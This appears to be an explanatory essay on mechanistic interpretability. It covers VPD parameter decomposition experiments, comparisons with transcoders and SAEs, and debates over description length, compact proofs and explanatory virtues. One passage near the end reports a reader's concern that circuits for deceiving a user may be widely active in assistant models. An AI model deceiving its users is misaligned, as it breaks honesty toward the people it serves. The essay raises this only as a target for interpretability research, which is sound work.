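| Subcomponents that run | Prediction loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
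| Unneeded ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the active subcomponents running, the loss rises by 0.23, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about a fifth. The damage looks much worse when measured by the compute needed to train a model to the same loss, because the last small improvements in a language model take most of its training. For comparison, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

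The loss is lower when the unneeded parts run at random strengths than when they are switched off, so together they still contribute somewhat to the model's performance.

The adversary, which searches for harmful removals, does far more damage. The measure of damage is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they differ. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. By 160 steps, removing only parts that VPD classifies as unimportant leaves a model much worse than this uniform one.

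Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, but they can't say how many steps a good one should survive. The count of 205 active subcomponents depends on a removal test that the decomposition passes only up to some strength, and it is unclear whether that strength is enough.

### Against transcoders

The comparison on the same model used transcoders instead of SAEs and covered only the MLPs. A per-layer transcoder's features write to the output of one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder's features can also write to later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the prediction loss rose. At the same sparsity, it rose less with VPD than with transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's activations. This held whether they measured sparsity by active items per matrix, active items per MLP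 or the number of parameters in the active items. They didn't compare the methods in bits.

That comparison favours VPD, which trains on the model's final output. When the transcoders also trained on the final output, VPD's lead disappeared in the conditions they had trained for, but they performed badly in other conditions. The conditions differ in what each transcoder receives, which is the original model's activations in a "clean" replacement and what the earlier transcoders produced in a replacement with errors.

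| Method | Rise in loss, clean inputs | Rise in loss, inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Transcoders trained on inputs with errors seem to learn to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying what each MLP does. VPD can't easily do this, since its parts are pieces of the original weights running in the original architecture. I think its stability is better evidence of faithfulness than its lead in the first comparison.

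VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the experimenters ignored importances below 0.1, which barely affects the prediction loss. To measure this, they showed a language model several texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out.

### Splitting, and whether two runs agree

VPD should resist the feature splitting seen in wider SAEs, because its adversary can switch the unneeded fragments of a split mechanism back on. In four runs with half to four times the capacity of the main run, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (under a slightly different definition of "in use"), and sparsity and accuracy were similar. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

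A second test is less convincing. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one match (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in a transcoder with about 32,000. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% when comparing the smallest run with the largest. But VPD's subcomponents may rarely have more than one match because they rarely have any. Between VPD runs that differed only in their random seed, the average best similarity was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write, 0.52 for the directions they read, and 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices. For per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way, it was 0.81.

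VPD finds about the same number of parts in each run, but not the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions. The parts described below come from one run, and another run might divide the same computation differently.

### Attention without heads

Attention has been hard to decompose with SAEs and transcoders. An attention layer has several heads (six in this model), and each compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from every earlier token. The better a token's key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that token. Researchers usually study one head at a time, although a single function may be spread across several.

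VPD splits the query and key matrices into rank-one pieces that run across all the heads, so the matching score is a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece. In the second layer, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were in use, which gives 720 pairs to examine instead of two dense matrices with over a million weights in total.

One pair of query and key pieces accounts for most of the layer's attention to the previous token. The query piece is active on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%, and the pair is strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. The same query piece also combines with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, active on 16% of tokens, to direct attention to the last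 boundary in the text.

A rarer query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It responds strongly to "is" in both "she is" and "it is", but its causal importance is usually high only when a word like "it" or "there" came before. After "she", no key piece matches the query piece, so removing it changes nothing. The detector is crude and sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

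### How the model gets from "princess" to "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction when the others were adversarially removed. They kept 150, counting a subcomponent separately at each word where it acts.

Two routes contribute most to the prediction of "her". In the first, two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP detect something like femaleness at the word "princess". Attention in the last layer copies this information to "lost", where another subcomponent raises the probability of "her". Removing that subcomponent changed the model's top prediction to "his". The second route starts at "lost", passes through the third layer's MLP and makes a pronoun more likely. For "The prince lost", the search kept 160 subcomponents, including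 95 of the original 150 at the same positions, but not the ones that carry femaleness.

Repeating the search without random or adversarial removals left only six subcomponents, nearly all of them on those two routes. These six alone predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's. But when an adversary could partly restore the discarded subcomponents, the probability dropped below 0.0005. The six produce the right answer but leave out the parts that suppress competing predictions.

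Naming six subcomponents out of 9,972 takes about 80 bits, and naming 150 takes about 2,000, not counting the bits needed to specify their positions. The shorter description is easy to read but wrong about how the model works. Even the longer one is incomplete, because the adversary could still lower the probability of "her" to 0.443. Neither list shows how one subcomponent's output becomes the next one's input. The links between subcomponents are estimates of influence from gradients and can't be run as a program.

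### Editing one part

If the parts are real, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a subcomponent in the third layer that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley, and replaced the direction it writes with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a model's weights. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit, with fewer side effects both near the emoticons and elsewhere. One trained on ten examples did better than the manual edit near the emoticons but worse across other text. The team calls the manual edit a cherry-picked example.

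A later Goodfire case study, done for an internal hackathon, used the same decomposition to make the model forget German. The experimenter started with 16 subcomponents linked to German and trained only their strengths, with a penalty for damaging English. The model's performance on German collapsed, but in many runs so did its performance on French, Spanish and Italian. Most of the 16 had automatically generated labels about foreign text in general. Just one label mentioned only German, so the experimenter tried training that subcomponent's strength alone.

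Training this single number took about four German tokens, whereas the LoRAs needed 32. It reversed the subcomponent's sign, which reduced the model's performance on German to chance with little damage to English. Performance on French and Spanish barely changed, although nothing in the training protected them. Performance on Italian did fall, and a closer look suggested that the subcomponent wasn't specific to German.

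As noted in the write-up, the token count makes the method look better than it is, because the decomposition had already used plenty of German text. The more interesting result is that the labels let someone spot and fix a badly specified experiment. A LoRA confined to the same weight matrix still damaged the other languages, so the location alone doesn't explain the result. The study didn't test whether features from an SAE could do as well. Both this study and the emoticon edit came from the group that built VPD, so neither is an independent test.

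### Does the model use few mechanisms per input?

By VPD's count, the prediction that a network needs only a small fraction of its parts on each input holds with a wide margin, though the loss rises by 0.23. The 205 active subcomponents contain between 1% and 3% as many numbers as the 28 million weights. With 8 bits for each attribution, as in the earlier examples, listing the active subcomponents takes about 4,400 bits per token, while sending a value for all 9,972 takes about 80,000. The list would stay shorter until about 3,750 subcomponents were active.

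The count is of subcomponents, but a mechanism may consist of several. Bushnaq and colleagues used the description-length formula to group subcomponents only after training, starting with each one on its own and merging pairs until merging no longer shortened the description. They didn't tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were already readable. The procedure compares importances only at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose query acts on one token and whose key acts on another. Grouping can't raise the number of active parts above 205, but it may raise their total rank, since a whole group becomes active when any member is needed.

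Even though the fraction is small, a full explanation of how the model processes an ordinary 20-token sentence would have to cover about 4,000 active subcomponents.

It is also unclear whether the sparsity would hold in larger models with more training. When Goodfire announced the work online, a reader objected that the circuits most worth finding, such as one for deceiving a user, might be active on a large share of tokens in a model trained to act as an assistant. A team member replied that VPD can find parts that are always active, as it did for attention to the previous token. He conceded that separating many such parts in the same layer would be hard, and impossible if they were always active together.

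## Do the two bit counts measure the same thing, and is the shortest description the right one?

The activation code takes L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits per input. If every component has rank one, the computation code takes α + log₂ C bits for each active component, so the two formulas look the same apart from their symbols. Both codes consist of a short list of indices with a number attached to each.

| | Activation code | Computation code |
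|---|---|---|
| Sent for each input | Active features and their strengths | Active components and their attributions |
| "Active" means | The encoder gives a strength above zero | Removing the component could change the output |
| Bits per name | log₂ D | log₂ C |
| Bits per value | B for each feature | α for each rank of a component |
| Sent once and not counted | A decoder with D directions | The C components |
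| Restriction on the parts | Each feature adds its own term to the reconstruction | The components add up to the trained weights |
| Error allowed | ε, on the activation or on the prediction loss | A tolerance on the output, for any combination of removals |
| Free settings | B and ε | α and the output tolerance |

The two messages contain different information. The activation message gives the receiver a vector, while the computation message identifies parts of the network, and the receiver also needs the input to run them.

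The values differ too. Rounding the strengths too coarsely damages the reconstruction, so ε sets a minimum for B. But the receiver doesn't use the attributions to run the network, so no error tolerance can set α.

The two codes can also need different error tolerances. In some toy models, Braun and colleagues also trained the selected components to match the network's hidden activations, to keep them from reaching the right output by a different computation. But according to theories of computation in superposition, idle components leave noise in those activations, which later nonlinear steps remove. If so, the selected components shouldn't match the activations exactly, and Braun and colleagues call the right balance an open problem. An activation code with a small ε would use bits to describe that noise, while a computation code should leave it out.

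Suppose one analysis of a layer saves 50 bits per token in describing the activations, and another saves 50 bits in describing the computation. The savings are equivalent only if the same receiver needs both messages, α counts bits that this receiver reads, and the two tolerances allow equally serious errors. The first condition fails for anyone who has the network, because they can use its weights to compute the next layer's activations from this layer's without another message.

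### The pentagon, counted both ways

The two counts come closest in the toy model with five features in two dimensions. Each of its five components holds one column of W, and these columns are also the directions that an ideal SAE would have in its dictionary. With D = C = 5 and B = α = 8, each active item takes 8 + 2.3 = 10.3 bits under either code. (Neither count includes the constant b, which Braun and colleagues treat as one component that is always active.)

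| Features in the text | Active features | Bits for the activation | Active components | Bits for the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 1 | 10.3 | 1 | 10.3 |
| French and computer code | 2 | 20.6 | 2 | 20.6 |
| French and a date | 1 | 10.3 | 3 | 31.0 |

The last row differs because of interference. The directions for French and for a date add up to exactly 0.62 times the direction for computer code. An SAE receives only that sum, so its shortest description is "computer code, at strength 0.62". The network's output depends on three components. The ones for French and the date produce the activation, and the one for computer code turns it into a false output. The SAE's description is a third as long as a description of these three components, but the only feature it names is absent from the text.

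If each feature appears independently on a tenth of inputs, such pairs make up 3.6% of inputs. Describing the activations then takes an average of 4.6 bits per input, and describing the computation takes 5.5.

The agreement in the other rows comes partly from setting α equal to B. With features this rare, any α above about 4.5 gives the same five components, but raising α from 8 to 80 would lengthen the description of a French text from 10.3 bits to 82.3. B can't be chosen freely in this way, because the procedure of Ayonrinde and colleagues takes the coarsest precision that meets the tolerance. So even here, where every feature has its own mechanism, the two totals match only if α is chosen to make them match.

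### One criterion for faithful explanations

In their ICML workshop paper *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to bring both kinds of method under a single criterion. They use category theory, but the idea can be explained with just a wiring diagram of boxes joined by wires. The weights determine what each box computes, and an interpretation gives each box a label that people can understand.

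We can explain such a network by labelling the boxes and combining the labels according to the wiring, or by describing what the boxes compute. Gauderis and colleagues require the two explanations to agree. A box labelled "detects animals" that responds to colour would fail this requirement, and so would an explanation that fits the network's behaviour but doesn't match its parts.

Many interpretations could pass this test, so they rank them with the two-part code, treating the network's function as the data:

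L(function) = L(explanation) + L(function | explanation).

The first term measures the explanation's complexity, and the second measures its faithfulness by counting the bits needed to correct it wherever it departs from the network. Statisticians usually minimise the sum of the two because their data are noisy. A trained network has no such noise, since its weights specify exactly what it computes. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a limit on the error and look for the least complex explanation within that limit.

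Both bit counts fit this template. Ayonrinde and colleagues limit the error in the activations, and Braun and colleagues limit it in the output. Gauderis and colleagues would apply the limit to every part, because otherwise "a mathematical function" would be a correct label for any box. Each label would then have to be detailed enough to reconstruct what its box computes.

Nobody can directly count the bits in an explanation in a person's head, so the measure is an upper bound with two parts. The representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the contents of the boxes. The interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to relate those contents to human concepts. Rewriting a network into simpler parts shortens the total only if it saves at least as many bits on representation as it adds to interpretation. This is the parsimony criterion.

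The paper has no experiments on trained networks. Its only numbers come from a worked example, a linear classifier that scores two animals and two colours from 64 input features. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

| Version of the classifier | Wiring (bits) | Weights (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour outputs share an intermediate layer | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
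| Colour output reads only its own inputs | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

Separating the colour output removes one wire and eight weights, so it shortens the description however many bits each wire or weight takes. Whether replacing the single matrix with a shared intermediate layer also shortens it depends on the constants. At 64 bits for each box or wire, the single matrix would take 2,240 bits and the version with the shared layer 2,304. The constants therefore determine the direction of the inequality for this step, although Gauderis and colleagues say that the direction matters more than the specific constants.

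Gauderis and colleagues' framework also doesn't convert bits of activation into bits of computation. Representation complexity covers the parts but not the list of parts active on each input, which is all that the two per-input counts include. Splitting a 768 by 768 matrix into 10,000 rank-one components increases the number of values to store 26-fold. They cite SPD among the methods that reduce representation complexity, but SPD would increase it if bits were counted as in their example.

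They do allow researchers to choose a different code that gives shorter descriptions to sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical networks. If that code ranks networks by how hard they are for humans to understand, then every compression improves the explanation. This is mathematically sound, but it assumes that the code has this ranking, which is what researchers want to establish. The paper has no procedure for measuring interpretation complexity, so researchers cannot yet check whether a given code ranks networks this way.

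They are optimistic because they conjecture that a capable network mostly exploits regularities that people can understand. They stress that their theorems don't depend on this conjecture. If it were false, they say, a code that tracks how hard a description is for people to understand would achieve no compression. A code that only seemed to track this difficulty could still compress, and the result might be shorter and harder to understand.

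### Counting the length of a proof

A third kind of length predates both formulas in the table. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (June 2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed judging an explanation by how much it shortens a proof about the network. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

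Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy, but this is the longest proof and requires no understanding. The empty proof is the shortest and guarantees nothing. Shorter proofs that still guarantee something have to use knowledge of the mechanism. The mechanism here is that the networks attend about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number just below it, and output the one they attend to most.

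One strategy uses little of this. It splits the network into three paths and shows that checking sequences with at most three distinct numbers is enough. More compact strategies avoid looping over triples of numbers by treating attention as depending almost entirely on the size of the number attended to and making worst-case assumptions about the rest.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
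|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full mechanism, without one algebraic trick | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The trick stops the proof from assuming two worst cases that can't occur together. Without it, a proof of about the same length gives a guarantee half as strong, so length alone doesn't measure the quality of an explanation. When Gross and colleagues compared networks at a fixed proof length, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the simplification behind the proof described the network more accurately.

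The biggest obstacle for Gross and colleagues resembles the one that Bushnaq and colleagues later had with harmful removals. A proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices at once, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why these small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

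Their networks had no MLP neurons. A follow-up, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), extended the approach to the neurons of small networks that add numbers on a clock face. Together, the neurons approximate an integral, much as a row of boxes approximates the area under a curve, and this interpretation shortened the proof. The paper describes this work as a first case study in rigorously compressing such nonlinear steps. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote that nobody yet knew how to scale compact proofs to much larger models while keeping the guarantees informative.

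Proof length could in principle put both kinds of description on one scale, because a proof can use facts about activations or parameters. But proof length is measured in operations, not bits, and none of the 102 proof strategies used an SAE or a parameter decomposition.

### Another code, another dataset, another setting

The length of a description depends on the code, but the standard argument in MDL theory is that this dependence hardly matters with enough data. A program that translates one programming language into another has a fixed length, so switching languages adds only a constant to the total, as *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* notes.

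The reply doesn't help much here, because neither count uses a general programming language. Suppose one of 10,000 parts is active on half of all tokens. Over a million tokens, naming it each time it is active takes 6.6 million bits if all names have the same length, while marking it "on" or "off" at every token takes 1 million. The gap grows with the data and is big enough to affect which decomposition is shortest.

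Allowing any program would bring back the constant but create a worse problem, because the shortest program for some data generally doesn't resemble the process that produced them, as *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* also points out. For the networks that Gross and colleagues trained, "return the largest of the four numbers" is a one-line program that agrees with the network on more than 99.9% of inputs. But it doesn't describe the network's use of attention, and it would also fit a network that worked completely differently.

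Defenders of description length can answer that they want the shortest description only among those that meet certain conditions. Braun and colleagues require the components to add up to the trained weights, and Gauderis and colleagues require each label to match its box. These conditions exclude the one-line program. They also do much to identify the mechanism, so the number of bits only ranks the descriptions that meet them.

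The shortest description also depends on the dataset. On the original data, where each feature appears on 10% of inputs, describing the pentagon's computation with five components takes 5.5 bits per input on average, and treating the whole network as one component of rank two takes 6.6. If each feature appears on 30% of inputs instead, with the same weights and α = 8, five components take at least 15.5 bits, while the single component takes 13.3 because it doesn't have to be named. So the same weights would have five mechanisms on the original dataset and one on the other.

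A description of what happens on each input has to depend on the inputs, which seems fair if the aim is to describe a network's behaviour on particular texts. The dependence is harder to accept if a "mechanism" is supposed to be a fact about the weights that still holds when the texts change.

As for free settings, they also appear in general accounts of understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) treats understanding as compression and looks for the model M that minimises

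L(past data | M) + λ L(M).

The weight λ reflects how much someone values a model that is easy to store and share relative to one that fits the data closely. The ordinary two-part code sets λ to 1, so each bit added to the model has to shorten the description of the data by at least one bit. A larger λ favors a simpler model over a closer fit, which can also prevent overfitting.

A free setting isn't a defect if people want explanations for different purposes. A researcher can also check whether an answer stays the same when the setting changes. In the pentagon, every α above about 4.5 gives five components on the original data, so five is at least a stable answer there. It would be reasonable to ask for the same check on a language model before treating a count of its mechanisms as a discovery.

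### Conciseness as one virtue among several

*Evaluating Explanations* opens with a real case in which two teams studying the same task proposed mechanisms for the same network that couldn't both be right. To help researchers choose between explanations that both seem to work, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the Explanatory Virtues Framework, a list of properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, drawn from four accounts in the philosophy of science.

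Conciseness, measured in bits, appears on the list as one of three forms of simplicity. The others are parsimony, which counts entities, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. Other virtues include:

- accuracy, the probability that the explanation gives to the data already observed
- fruitfulness, the probability that it gives to new data
- co-explanation, how much better it accounts for many observations together than one at a time
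- falsifiability, whether it makes predictions that could fail
- being hard to vary, so that nobody can easily adjust it to fit contrary evidence
- appeal to general laws

Of these, they consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations. They require any scientific explanation to be falsifiable.

The list is less of a rival to MDL than it looks. The negative logarithm of accuracy is the length of the data given the model, which is the second half of the two-part code. Their formal definition of "hard to vary" is closer still. An explanation E qualifies if it is at a local maximum of

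log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc is accuracy and k is a measure of complexity. If both terms are in bits, this is the two-part description length with its sign reversed. A hard-to-vary explanation is therefore one that no small edit can shorten, counting the bits needed to correct its errors.

Message length can't measure fruitfulness, because the sender can't know future data when writing the message. A short description often predicts well, which is a reason to test it on new inputs, but the test is still necessary. Message length also doesn't measure falsifiability or whether an explanation traces causes step by step.

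Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider description length only a partial guide to SAEs, because some SAE features have little effect on the model's later computation. Researchers can add or change these features without consequences, so explanations built from them are easy to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider ensuring that features matter downstream an open problem.

They rate compact proofs more highly because a proof rewards both accuracy and simplicity, and usually needs a causal mechanism to guarantee anything useful. They also name *Interpretability in Parameter Space* as an early exploration of compression as a function of explanation, but they don't score it.

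The remaining objection is that a short description may be impossible to read. The developers of these methods largely agree. In their companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that explanations are "not *merely* compressions" but the particular compressions that help someone understand. Gauderis and colleagues also separate conciseness from value in a summary for computational creativity researchers. Ayonrinde and colleagues account for this objection in their method by requiring independent additivity.

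Defenders can add that compression has often produced parts that people can label, as it did with VPD. The labels show that individual parts are readable, but a list of them may still be hard to understand. The 150 subcomponents behind "The princess lost her" take about 2,000 bits to name, the same as 250 characters of plain text. Someone can read 250 characters in a few seconds, but to use the list, they would have to know what each of the 150 subcomponents does and how it affects the others.

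Gauderis and colleagues suggest one reason for this gap. Standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, who can unpack any short code instantly. They point to epiplexity, a newer measure designed for observers with limited computing power, and suggest it may suit human readers better. They haven't yet used it to compare decompositions.
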